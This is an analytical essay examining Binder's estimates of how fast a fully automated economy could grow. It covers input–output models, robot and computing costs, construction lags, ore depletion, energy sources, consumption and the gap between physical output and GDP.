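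Binder expects an automated economy to operate somewhere between emergency utilisation and 168 hours a week, since robots could do maintenance faster than people. The emergency rate is a safer guide, because the 168-hour figure is probably too high even apart from maintenance. The manufacturing figures come from a survey of plants, but for mining and construction Binder uses labour statistics, which give the average employee's working week as 46 and 40 hours. A mine that runs day and night with several crews would therefore be counted as idle for most of the week, and the calculation would overstate its spare capacity.

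### Robots and computing as two extra industries

*The AI Industrial Explosion* includes the cost of automated labour by adding an industry that makes robot bodies and another that runs data centres, for a total of 400 industries.

The central estimate is that a robot body costs $30,000 and, by working nearly all the time, replaces about four full-time workers who each cost $70,000 a year. An industry therefore needs about 10 cents' worth of robots for every dollar it spends each year on physical labour. Robots are capital, so they enter the matrix B. The recipe for robots is an average of the recipes for machinery (40%), electronics (30%), motor vehicles (20%) and electrical equipment (10%). Binder assumes that a robot factory needs as much capital as a car factory.

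Replacing any worker also requires computing, even when a robot does the job, because the robots' control software would run in data centres. Binder starts from Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10¹⁵ operations per second are probably enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips performs about 30 times as many. It can run all year, while people work about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, so one server could replace about 130 workers. Including its share of the building, cooling and power supply, the server costs about $425,000, or roughly 5 cents for every dollar of yearly wages it replaces.

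Industries rent this computing from data centres, which own the servers and pay for the electricity, so the computing enters the matrix A as a purchased service. At a rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour and 80% utilisation, a server earns about $140,000 a year. A data centre therefore needs about three dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly revenue.

Suppose an industry spends 30 cents of each dollar of output on wages, including 20 cents for physical work. Replacing its workers would take 2 cents' worth of robots and 1.5 cents' worth of capital in the data centres that serve it. If the industry already owns a dollar of buildings and equipment per dollar of yearly output, automation increases the capital it depends on by only 3.5%.

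That is why pricing labour makes little difference in the central case. In the costliest case, a robot body costs $300,000 and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing. None of the rates below allow for construction delays or the depletion of natural resources.

| Utilisation | Growth with free labour | Growth at central labour cost | Growth at tenfold labour cost | Doubling time at central cost | Doubling time at tenfold cost |
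|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Full production | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.97 years | 1.7 years |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.88 years | 1.5 years |
| 168 hours a week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.55 years | 1.0 year |

In his later article, Binder writes that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect the growth rate significantly. But by his own figures, the increase cuts growth at emergency utilisation from 0.79 to 0.46 a year and adds more than seven months to the doubling time. The economy would still grow far faster than any today, but robots and computing would no longer be a minor expense.

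Costs could also be higher than in the tenfold case. Carlsmith's range for the computing needed to match the human brain covers four orders of magnitude, so its upper end is about a hundred times the central figure. Extending the table linearly to a hundredfold cost for both robots and computing gives a doubling time of around ten years. This combination is unlikely, because it is hard to imagine a mass-produced robot costing $3 million, and AI systems already do many tasks with less computing than a brain would need. Still, the one-year doubling time depends on machine labour being cheap.

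### What a fast-growing economy would produce

The solution x gives the mix of industries as well as the growth rate. The shares below, from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, are for the central labour cost.

| Industry | Share of US output now | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
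| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The first six industries produce about a tenth of US output now and would produce more than three-fifths of it at maximum growth. Machinery's share would increase the most, to about sixteen times its present level. Robots and data centres would together make up less than 2% of output, even in an economy run by robots. These shares use today's prices, which would change a great deal as the economy reorganised.

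The mix of industries probably also explains why this calculation gives faster growth than Forethought's manufacturing ratio, which implies a doubling time of 1.8 years if a tenth of capital wears out each year. Binder counts mines, power stations and roads as capital, which should make growth slower. But the economy he models produces only what expansion requires, and it can put most of its resources into industries that make capital goods directly, such as machinery.

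### Other countries and coarser tables

To check whether US industry is unusually good at reproducing itself, Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 OECD members, using 2018 tables with 45 industries. Two results are unreliable. Ireland's rate of 1.14 a year is too high because multinational companies record profits there on goods they make elsewhere, and Britain's rate of 0.92 seems to come from faulty capital data. Rates in the other 16 countries range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. Their average is 0.54, the same as the US rate, which means a doubling time of 1.3 years.

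So the result does not depend on anything peculiar to the United States. But the ranking of countries is odd, with Greece about 30% faster than Germany, which has a much stronger machinery industry. Differences in how national statisticians value capital probably account for much of the spread, in which case no single country's figure is very precise. The sample does not include China, the world's largest manufacturer.

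The US figures may contain a milder version of Ireland's problem. An American company that designs chips and pays a Taiwanese firm to make them can record the sales at home without owning a chip factory, but a self-sufficient economy would have to build one. If such companies are common in an industry, the tables understate how much capital its products require.

The US rate is 0.54 with 45 industries and 0.61 with the detailed tables. Binder attributes the gap to the coarser categories and expects that more detailed tables would bring the typical OECD country close to 0.6. That may be right, but the two US estimates also differ in their source of capital data and their method of dividing capital into types, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of detail.

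Theory does not settle the direction either. *The Effects of Aggregation on the Perron Root and its Corresponding Eigenvector* (Dietzenbacher, 1986) shows that merging industries generally changes the largest eigenvalue of an input–output matrix, and can raise or lower it. The eigenvalue stays the same if the merged industries have the same relative sizes in today's economy as in the steadily growing one. Suppose a table merges cranes with lawnmowers. An expanding economy needs only the cranes, but the table averages the inputs needed to make both. If lawnmower factories use more capital per dollar of output than crane factories, merging makes growth look too slow, and if they use less, too fast.

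### How far to trust the capital figures

The same issue affects the 398-industry calculation. Its data on purchased inputs are detailed, but BEA reports capital for only about 70 broad industries, so Binder gives each detailed industry the capital per dollar of output of its broad industry. A maker of machine tools and a maker of air conditioners may therefore get the same figure even if one needs twice as much equipment per dollar of output as the other.

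Economists who worked with slow-growing economies could afford to worry less about this. Kogelschatz cites a formula by András Bródy for how errors in the two matrices change the growth rate:

change in g ≈ −(g × error in B + error in A), with weights for the importance of each industry.

At a growth rate of 3% a year, an error in A matters about 30 times as much as an equally large error in B. Bródy welcomed this because capital is so hard to measure, and Kogelschatz adds that data for B were hardly available even for Germany. At a growth rate of 0.6 a year, the factor is less than 2, so poor capital data matter much more for an economy that doubles every year. If every industry needed 20% more capital than the tables imply, growth with free labour at current utilisation would fall from 0.61 to about 0.5 a year.

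Binder's estimate may err in that direction partly because it uses the net value of capital (its value after depreciation). A machine that runs perfectly for ten years and then fails may be worth half its original price after five, but it still produces as much as when it was new. Expanding production requires new machines at full price. If all capital behaved like this and the average asset were halfway through its life, new capacity would cost twice what the tables imply. The growth rate would fall by somewhat less than half, because few machines in a young stock need replacing, and the doubling time would be close to two years.

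Real equipment lies between this extreme and the opposite one, in which output declines as fast as value. Binder points out that much of measured depreciation reflects obsolescence rather than physical wear. He says his estimate may therefore be too low, since nothing becomes obsolete in a calculation without technical progress. But a machine that has lost value only through obsolescence still produces as much as before, so the matrix B also understates the cost of new capacity. At growth rates this high, understating that cost probably affects the estimate more than overstating depreciation does.

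### Dollars and fixed recipes

The growth rate is meant to describe physical output, but it can be calculated from tables in dollars. Converting steel from dollars to tonnes multiplies every entry in the steel row by some number and divides every entry in the steel column by the same number, which leaves the solution for g unchanged. The growth rate would therefore be the same at any set of prices, including the very different prices of an automated economy, as long as all buyers pay the same price for the same good.

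Input–output tables can misstate physical requirements when buyers pay different prices for the same good, or when one category contains different goods. If power companies pay more per tonne for steel than carmakers do, the tables overstate how much steel power stations need. Binder considers the categories detailed enough for spending to track tonnes and kilowatt-hours closely. This is plausible for electricity or cement but harder to accept for electronics, where a dollar can buy very different things.

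The assumption of fixed recipes matters more. Leontief's steel forecast is some evidence that recipes change slowly, but it covered one material over five years. Binder's economy would have sixteen times the present share of machinery, so his recipes have to hold in conditions very different from those the Census Bureau observed.

Some of the recipes would make little sense in an automated economy. The data-centre industry, for example, spends about 45% of its revenue on purchased inputs, including advertising and real estate, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* keeps nearly all of them. Under fixed recipes, firms would also go on needing legal services, although Binder argues elsewhere that whether AI can replace lawyers is irrelevant to how fast the economy can grow. Firms could probably do without most of these services, and growth would then be faster.

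Von Neumann's theory supports this conclusion. An additional recipe can never lower an economy's maximum growth rate, because the economy doesn't have to use it. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets industries choose among recipes from US tables going back to 1947.

The fixed recipes assume that miners can keep finding ore of the same quality, and that a new factory starts producing as soon as the economy has made its parts. Both assumptions are too optimistic, and correcting either one lowers the estimated growth rate.

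## Construction delays, raw materials, energy and consumption

At emergency utilisation and the central labour cost, an automated economy could grow at a rate of at most 0.79 a year, which would double its output in under 11 months. Construction delays, poorer ores, costlier energy and consumption lengthen the doubling time to closer to two years. Consumption adds the most time, followed by a switch away from fossil fuels.

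### Construction delays

A construction lag is the time between using resources to build capital and that capital starting to produce. Steel in a half-finished factory produces nothing, while the same steel in a finished machine could already be helping to make more machines.

Suppose all capital takes L years to complete, and let a be the yearly output per unit of working capital after replacing whatever wears out. The capital that starts work today comes from output that the economy invested L years ago, when that output was only e^(−gL) times its present size. If the economy reinvests everything, its growth rate is therefore

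g = a × e^(−gL).

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because a given lag reduces growth more when the economy is growing faster. Repeated substitution solves the equation. For a = 0.8 and a lag of six months, putting g = 0.8 into the right-hand side gives 0.54. Putting in 0.54 gives 0.61, and putting in 0.61 gives 0.59, where the answer settles. The lag lengthens the doubling time from 0.87 to 1.17 years.

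*Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025), a survey of mathematical methods in growth theory, gives the same equation for a model that goes back to Michał Kalecki's work in 1935. The survey describes the solution as both the highest growth rate the economy can attain and its interest rate. A builder who borrows for L years at that rate must repay e^(gL) times the loan, so the equation already includes the cost of financing slow projects.

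Delays matter far more to a fast-growing economy than to a slow one. A two-year delay would reduce a growth rate of 0.03 a year to 0.028, but it would reduce a rate of 0.8 to 0.38. The exact pattern of delays matters less. If delays followed an exponential distribution with an average of six months, growth in the example would be 0.61 a year, compared with 0.59 if every delay lasted exactly six months.

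Growth might also be uneven. Bambi (2008), in *Endogenous growth and time-to-build*, proved that an economy of this type has only one steady growth rate and oscillates as it approaches that rate. A burst of construction produces a burst of new capacity after the construction delay, and the added output makes another burst of construction possible.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the formula to all 400 industries. Buildings and other structures, which make up about 49% of capital by value, have one lag, and equipment has another. The calculation multiplies each capital requirement by e^(gL) and repeats until the growth rate stops changing. These are the growth rates per year at emergency utilisation:

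| Equipment lag | No lag for structures | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 5 weeks | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Even in the worst case considered here, output doubles in a year and a half. With six-month lags for everything, the detailed model gives 0.58, almost the same result as the one-line formula.

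### How long factories and mines take to build

The lag between adding materials to a factory and starting production averages about half the construction time, because builders add the materials gradually. A factory that takes a year to build has a lag of roughly six months.

Binder cites Tesla's car factory in Shanghai as an example of current best practice and says it took 168 days, or about six months, to build. That is too short, because the 168 days were working days, which span nearly eight months, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time*. PMI's *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020) gives the same count, from permits to the final electrical work. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Shanghai* (2019), drawing on a Tesla report, puts the total at ten months.

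Getting a factory into operation takes longer still. Tesla's later battery plant in the same district took nine months from groundbreaking to operation, three months less than the car factory, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025). The car factory therefore took about a year.

This correction does not affect Binder's final estimate, which assumes average lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Six months is about right for a factory that takes a year to build. Most factories now take one to two years, so the estimate assumes only that an automated economy can build as fast as today's fastest builders. Binder thinks robots working around the clock could finish structures in three to six months.

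Mines take much longer. One critic of Forethought's estimate pointed out that a new mine typically needs more than a decade of exploration and feasibility studies, 1.8 years of planning and permits, and 2.6 years of construction. But an economy can still double every year when mines take three years to build, if it starts enough mines now to have eight times as many in three years.

Starting construction early ties up more investment, and the lag formula can estimate how much. A construction time of 2.6 years means a lag of about 1.3 years. At a growth rate of 0.6, e^(0.6 × 1.3) is 2.2, so mines would tie up about twice as much of the economy's investment as they would without the delay. In Binder's model, doubling the capital needs of all mines and oil wells reduces growth from 0.79 to 0.70.

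Exploration is a harder problem. An economy growing at 0.6 a year becomes 400 times as large in ten years, and no one could sensibly start looking now for all the ore it would need by then. An automated economy would have to explore much faster than today's mining companies do, or rely at first on deposits that geologists have already found.

Averages can also hide slow projects in other industries. Advanced chip factories depend on a long chain of specialised suppliers, and Binder acknowledges that his categories may be too broad to show a bottleneck there.

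### Poorer ores

Mining companies tend to use the richest deposits first. As the economy expands, they have to turn to lower-grade ore, which contains less metal. If the grade halves, they have to dig, haul and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore assumes that the capital a mine needs per tonne of metal is inversely proportional to the grade. The cost of smelting stays the same, because mills first turn both rich and poor ore into a concentrate of standard quality.

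The evidence roughly supports this assumption. Fizaine and Court (2015), whom Binder cites, studied 34 metals and found that halving the ore grade raises the energy used in the whole process, from mining to finished metal, by about half. Studies of mining and milling alone find a steeper increase, because poorer ore also needs finer grinding.

Of the metals industry uses in bulk, copper is the most likely to become a problem. The average grade of copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% now. Nearly all the copper ever mined, some 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the economy's capital would take about 800 million tonnes more. Binder estimates that mining this much would lower the grade of the poorest ore in use to 0.37%, at which a mine would need 0.5 / 0.37 = 1.4 times as much capital per tonne of copper.

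The table gives his estimates of how much more capital mines would need per tonne of metal as the economy grew:

| Metal | Economy twice today's size | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Rare earths (dysprosium) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

The tenfold figure for copper looks too low. Ten times today's stock would be 8 billion tonnes, so miners would have to extract another 7.2 billion. Yet the estimates Binder cites put all copper resources, including undiscovered deposits, at 5 to 6 billion tonnes. The ore would also have a grade of about 0.15%, below the roughly 0.2% that conventional mills need to process it profitably. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and getting them out would take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

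Manufacturers would probably switch from copper to aluminium long before that. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. Iron, the main ingredient of an expanding industrial economy, is also abundant, and the best iron ores are only about twice as rich as the worst.

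Costlier metals would do little to slow growth because mining is such a small part of the economy. Binder puts it at about 1% of output. If an input makes up 1% of costs, doubling its price raises costs by only 1%. The next table shows how the maximum growth rate, 0.79 a year at the outset, falls as extraction needs more capital:

| Industry affected | Twice the capital | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
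|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| All extraction, including coal and other minerals | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

For the first several doublings, realistic increases in the capital needed to mine metals would reduce growth by only about 0.02 a year. This estimate leaves out the extra energy mines would need. In Chile's copper mines, for instance, energy use rose by 46% over a decade in which ore grades fell by a quarter. The estimate also leaves out the option of using less of a metal or replacing it, which could reduce the slowdown. Both corrections are probably small compared with the effect of oil and gas.

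### Oil and other fossil fuels

Unlike copper, oil can't be reused once it is burned. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates very roughly that a third of past extraction, or 500 billion barrels, went into making today's capital, for example as fuel for producing steel and cement.

Building the same amount of capital again would take another 500 billion barrels of oil. Transport and other uses in the meantime would bring the total to 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. That is possible, though producers would have to rely more on expensive sources. Middle Eastern fields break even at about $27 a barrel, compared with $65 for Canadian-style oil sands and $90 for Arctic oil. Growing to five times today's size would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, far more than remain.

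An economy that doubled every year and kept using oil as today's does would run short of oil during its second or third year of growth. It could avoid this shortage by making liquid fuel from coal or natural gas, as some chemical plants already do commercially. The world has used only about 16% of its recoverable gas, and gas supply would not become a serious constraint until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last much longer.

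The climate sets an earlier limit. Burning enough coal and gas to power an economy many times larger than today's would cause catastrophic warming, so Binder expects a long expansion to need other sources of energy.

### Growth on solar or nuclear power

To estimate how much giving up fossil fuels would slow growth, Binder removed them from every industry's inputs and substituted electricity. One unit of electricity replaces three units of energy from fuel, because electric motors waste much less energy than engines. Total electricity use rises by 42%. He then modelled the whole grid running on one source at a time, using cost estimates from a US government laboratory. The growth rates below are for emergency utilisation, without construction lags.

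| Energy source | Growth at 2023 costs | Growth at 2030 costs | Doubling time at 2030 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels, present extraction costs | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Fossil fuels, oil and gas needing 5 times the capital | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 1.0 year |
| Wind without storage | 0.57 | 0.65 | 1.1 years |
| Solar with 4 hours of batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
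| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.4 years |

The figures for solar and wind without storage are too favourable, because neither source alone can keep factories running day and night. Even four hours of batteries would not last until morning, so an economy that relied entirely on solar power would need more storage or have to leave many machines idle at night.

A nuclear economy would avoid that problem, but delays would slow its growth more. If a reactor took six years to build, its lag would be about three years. At a growth rate of 0.4 a year, that lag would multiply the resources the economy gave up to build the reactor by 3.3. A mixture of sources would probably do better than any single source, though Binder did not model a mixed grid with all the storage and transmission lines it would need.

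The payback times of individual industries show why electricity matters so much. An industry's payback time is how long it takes to make as much of its own product as the economy used, directly and indirectly, to build it. A power station, for example, has to generate as much electricity as its builders, the steelworks that supplied them and the rest of the supply chain used in building it.

Binder calculated these times for a version of the automated economy without the buildings and equipment that only human workers need. With today's energy sources, this version could grow by 1.15 a year instead of 0.79.

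| Industry | Payback time with today's energy | Payback time when electrified with solar |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 19 months |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Machine shops | 19 days | 19 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Material-handling equipment | 17 days | 17 days |
| Data centres | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Maximum growth of the whole economy** | **1.15 a year** | **0.48 a year** |

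An economy can't grow faster than 1 divided by the payback time of any industry it depends on. With today's energy sources, the limit set by electricity is too high to be informative. Power stations could support growth of up to 12 a year if the economy produced only electricity, but it also has to make steel, machines and everything else. With solar power, electricity alone limits growth to 0.64 a year, not far above the 0.48 that the whole economy achieves.

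Cheaper energy would therefore help an electrified economy a great deal, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* predicts that solar growth will improve as costs fall. Solar panels designed to last one year instead of 25 could in principle recoup the inputs used to make them much sooner, though no one makes such panels at scale. Even if all energy were free, the economy with a maximum growth rate of 1.15 a year would grow at only about 1.5 a year, because it would still have to build machine tools and steelworks.

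### Consumption

All the rates so far assume that the owners of the automated economy reinvest everything. Economists often use a rule from Frank Ramsey's theory of saving to work out how much owners would want to consume. The rule compares the benefit of consuming something now with the benefit of investing it and consuming more later.

Investing yields a return of r a year, but two things make people less willing to wait to consume. They may value future consumption less simply because it is in the future, at a discount rate of ρ a year. They will also be richer by then, so an extra unit of consumption will benefit them less. If consumption grows at rate g, the value of an extra unit falls by θg a year, where θ measures how quickly that value falls as consumption rises. With θ = 1, someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much benefit from an extra unit, and with θ = 2, a quarter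 as much.

People have the right balance when the return exactly makes up for both effects, so that r = ρ + θg. Rearranging gives the growth rate they would choose:

g = (r − ρ) / θ.

In an automated economy, the return on capital, r, equals the maximum growth rate, by von Neumann's theorem. If the economy grows at rate g, people reinvest a share g/r of the output left after replacing worn-out capital. This also holds when construction takes time, provided that r is the maximum growth rate after allowing for the delay.

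Estimates of θ mostly lie between 1 and 2. Drupp and colleagues (2018), whom Binder cites, asked more than 200 economists, whose most common answer was 1 and whose average was 1.35. For a maximum rate of 0.59 a year, the rule gives these results:

| θ | ρ | Share reinvested | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 97% | 0.57 | 1.2 years |
| 1.5 | 2% | 64% | 0.38 | 1.8 years |
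| 1.5 | 10% | 55% | 0.33 | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 10% | 42% | 0.25 | 2.8 years |
| 4 | 2% | 24% | 0.14 | 4.9 years |

Small changes in θ make a large difference, and the evidence about θ comes from people who earned returns of a few per cent a year. No one has observed how people save when capital returns 59%. A discount rate as high as 10% could reflect danger as well as impatience. Owners who feared that a war, a political upheaval or an AI disaster might destroy their wealth would have good reason to consume more of it now.

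In Binder's simpler example, an economy reinvests half of its output and doubles every 20 months. Consumption doubles every 20 months too, so people would soon consume far more than they do today. The example implies a maximum growth rate of about 0.83 a year, close to the emergency rate before any allowance for delays or depletion. If the maximum were 0.59, an economy that reinvested half of its output would double every 28 months.

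### Who would want so much output?

Some sceptics doubt that demand could keep up with output. They argue that companies make things because somebody eventually wants them, and nobody wants to buy a car every other day. If human wants grow slowly, investors would have no reason to keep doubling the number of factories.

For the first few doublings, there would be plenty of unmet demand. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, even without any new kinds of goods. That is over three doublings, or about seven years if output doubled every two years.

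However, people's unmet needs support growth only if they can pay for the goods they want. If robots replaced most workers, many of the people with the greatest unmet needs would have no wages. They could buy goods only if they owned some of the machines or received part of the income from them through taxes or gifts.

Owners might also keep investing for reasons unrelated to consumption. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to keep up with their rivals. Suppose two countries start at the same size, and each could grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first will have 2.2 times the other's productive capacity after two years. An arms race or a government's plans to remake the world according to its ideology could absorb almost any amount of output.

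Competition is a good reason to expect some owners, though not necessarily all, to save a great deal, and those who did would soon own most of the capital. Governments could tax or limit the expansion, and rivals could agree to slow down. The sceptics may also be right that θ in the Ramsey rule rises as people get richer. With θ at 4, output would double in about five years, still more than four times as fast as today.

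### The combined estimate

*The AI Industrial Explosion* combines the four effects. It doubles the capital that mines and oil and gas wells need, to account for both poorer ore and the cost of replacing fossil fuels. It also adds lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment. For consumption, its results correspond to a θ of about 1.5 and a discount rate of about 10%.

| Growth rate per year | Current utilisation | Full production | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
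|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central labour cost | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Plus construction lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Plus consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

If the owners reinvested everything, output would double in 1.2 years at emergency utilisation and in about nine months if plants ran all the time. If some output were consumed instead, the doubling times would be 2.2 years and 1.2 years respectively.

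The combined estimate probably allows too little for energy. Doubling the capital needs of mines and wells reduces growth to 0.70 a year, but Binder's own calculation for solar power with batteries gives 0.45 at 2030 costs. Using the one-line formula to add a similar average lag lowers that to about 0.40, or a doubling time of 1.7 years if everything is reinvested. With the same allowance for consumption, the doubling time would be about three and a half years. An automated economy could grow faster while it still burned fossil fuels, or once solar panels and batteries became much cheaper to make.

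## Tasks that still need people, and the difference between physical output and GDP

All the estimates so far assume that machines can do every task in production. Many economists doubt this and argue that whatever machines can't do will eventually limit growth. Benjamin Jones made this argument in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, his review of Davidson's report. In 2018 an Illinois farmer with a single combine harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. Yet agriculture has shrunk from about half of US GDP to a couple of per cent, so further progress in farming hardly affects the total. Jones expects that as AI gets better at some tasks, the economy will likewise depend more on the others.

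Tasks that still need people could slow growth in two ways. They could slow physical production, for example if no factory could open without a human inspector. Or they could take up a growing share of what people spend, which would slow GDP growth without slowing physical production.

### The ceiling on output

Economists usually model bottlenecks in production with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. Let H be the amount of work done on tasks that only people can do, and M the amount done on tasks that machines can do. If both equal 1 today, output relative to today is

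Y = (w × H^ρ + (1 − w) × M^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight w is the share of today's costs that goes to human tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily human and machine work can replace each other. If σ is 0.5 and the price of human work rises 10% relative to machine work, firms reduce the ratio of human to machine work by about 5%.

When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so M^ρ shrinks towards zero as machines do more and more work. If the amount of human work stays at 1, output approaches a ceiling:

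ceiling = w^(1/ρ) = (1/w)^(σ/(1 − σ)).

If human tasks have a weight of 5%, output can rise to at most 20 times today's level when the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and to at most 20³ = 8,000 times when it is 0.75.

Output would grow quickly at first, then more slowly. If σ is 0.5 and machine work doubles every year, output would be 1.9 times today's level after one year, 3.5 times after two and 9.1 times after four, but in the fifth year it would grow by only 37%. Growth would slow sooner if building machines also required the human tasks, because machine work could not then keep doubling.

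The published estimates of σ barely narrow down the height of the ceiling. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, cites a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labour in the United States. With a 5% weight, the ceiling would be about 12 times today's output if σ is 0.45 and about 500 million times if it is 0.87.

The lower end of the estimates may be the better guide, because the ceiling depends on substitution between tasks, whereas the estimates measure substitution between capital and labour. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the two differ because firms also respond to higher wages by giving more tasks to machines. This makes labour look easier to replace than the remaining human tasks are.

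### Moving workers to the remaining tasks

The ceiling on output rises if people who lose their jobs to machines take up the tasks that still need people. Binder argues that if one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers. His argument holds even if one task can't substitute for another. As output grows, the share of workers doing the human tasks rises in proportion, from 5% to 100%.

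It is a coincidence that this figure matches the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5, where nobody changes jobs. When workers do move and some substitution is possible, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives a higher ceiling of (1/w)^(1/(1 − σ)). The table shows the ceiling as a multiple of today's output:

| Elasticity | 5% human tasks, workers stay | 5%, workers move | 25% human tasks, workers stay | 25%, workers move |
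|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 4.5 | 89 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 8,000 | 160,000 | 64 | 256 |

Binder's argument assumes that almost anyone can quickly learn the remaining tasks. The US workforce is about 165 million people, so the 5% doing those tasks at the start would be about 8 million. If output doubled every year without any substitution, another 8 million people would have to switch to the human tasks in the first year and 66 million in the fourth. They would also have to be willing to do the work and able to move to where it was.

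That might be realistic for inspecting finished goods, but not for a skill that takes three years to learn. Unless training began in advance, neither the number of qualified people nor the output of anything that required them would rise until the fourth year. If only half the workforce could ever learn the tasks, growth would be limited to tenfold, or a little over three doublings.

*Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarises a study by Manning and Aguirre of how well American workers could adapt to AI. Many of the workers most exposed to AI are well placed to adapt, but 7.2 million, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt. The study is less informative about how workers would fare if tens of millions of them changed jobs in a single year.

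An automated economy could also buy human work through trade. Binder adds that someone would probably have automated the last tasks by the time output had grown twentyfold. Unlike the rest of his calculation, this relies on a forecast of technical progress, but the incentive to automate them would be very strong. Erdil and Besiroglu show that if firms automate tasks at a steady pace, growth is slow at first and extremely fast near the end, because the last tasks hold back everything else.

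Only tasks needed to make machines, materials and energy can slow the expansion of industry itself. But governments could add human tasks to industry by requiring a person to approve certain decisions, and companies might do the same if they could not trust their AI systems. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which such concerns keep 25% of tasks human and the elasticity is 1/3. Output could then grow only eightfold, even if workers moved freely between tasks. They define explosive growth as at least 30% a year, and an eightfold rise would have to happen within eight years to average that rate.

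### Why GDP could grow more slowly than physical output

Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth of all final goods and services, weighted by how much buyers spend on each. If a product becomes so cheap that total spending on it falls, its growth counts for less. Services that still take as much human time as before become relatively expensive, and spending shifts towards them. Economists call this the Baumol effect, or cost disease.

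The following example uses invented numbers. People initially spend half their money on machine-made goods and half on services that other people provide. The supply of goods doubles every year, the supply of services stays the same, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5.

| Year | Quantity of goods | Price of goods relative to services | Share of spending on goods | Real GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
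| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 33% | 1.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/16 | 20% | 1.60 |
| 3 | 8 | 1/64 | 11% | 1.78 |
| 5 | 32 | 1/1,024 | 3% | 1.94 |

At this elasticity, people buy twice as many goods only if their relative price falls by three-quarters, so spending on goods halves relative to spending on services. After five years the economy makes 32 times as many goods, but real GDP has less than doubled and is growing by only about 2% a year.

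Coey (2025) describes the same effect for computer code. If AI makes code very cheap, the output of code can grow explosively while its contribution to GDP growth falls towards zero. Coey stresses that people could still become far richer. Growth fades only after GDP has risen, and the rise can be large when human services start with a small share of spending.

The example leaves out investment, but GDP includes new factories and machines as well as consumption. If owners kept spending half their income on new capital, and the quantity they bought doubled every year, investment alone would add 0.35 a year to real GDP growth, enough to double GDP in two years. The Baumol effect would therefore slow GDP growth much more in an economy that consumed most of its income than in one that reinvested it.

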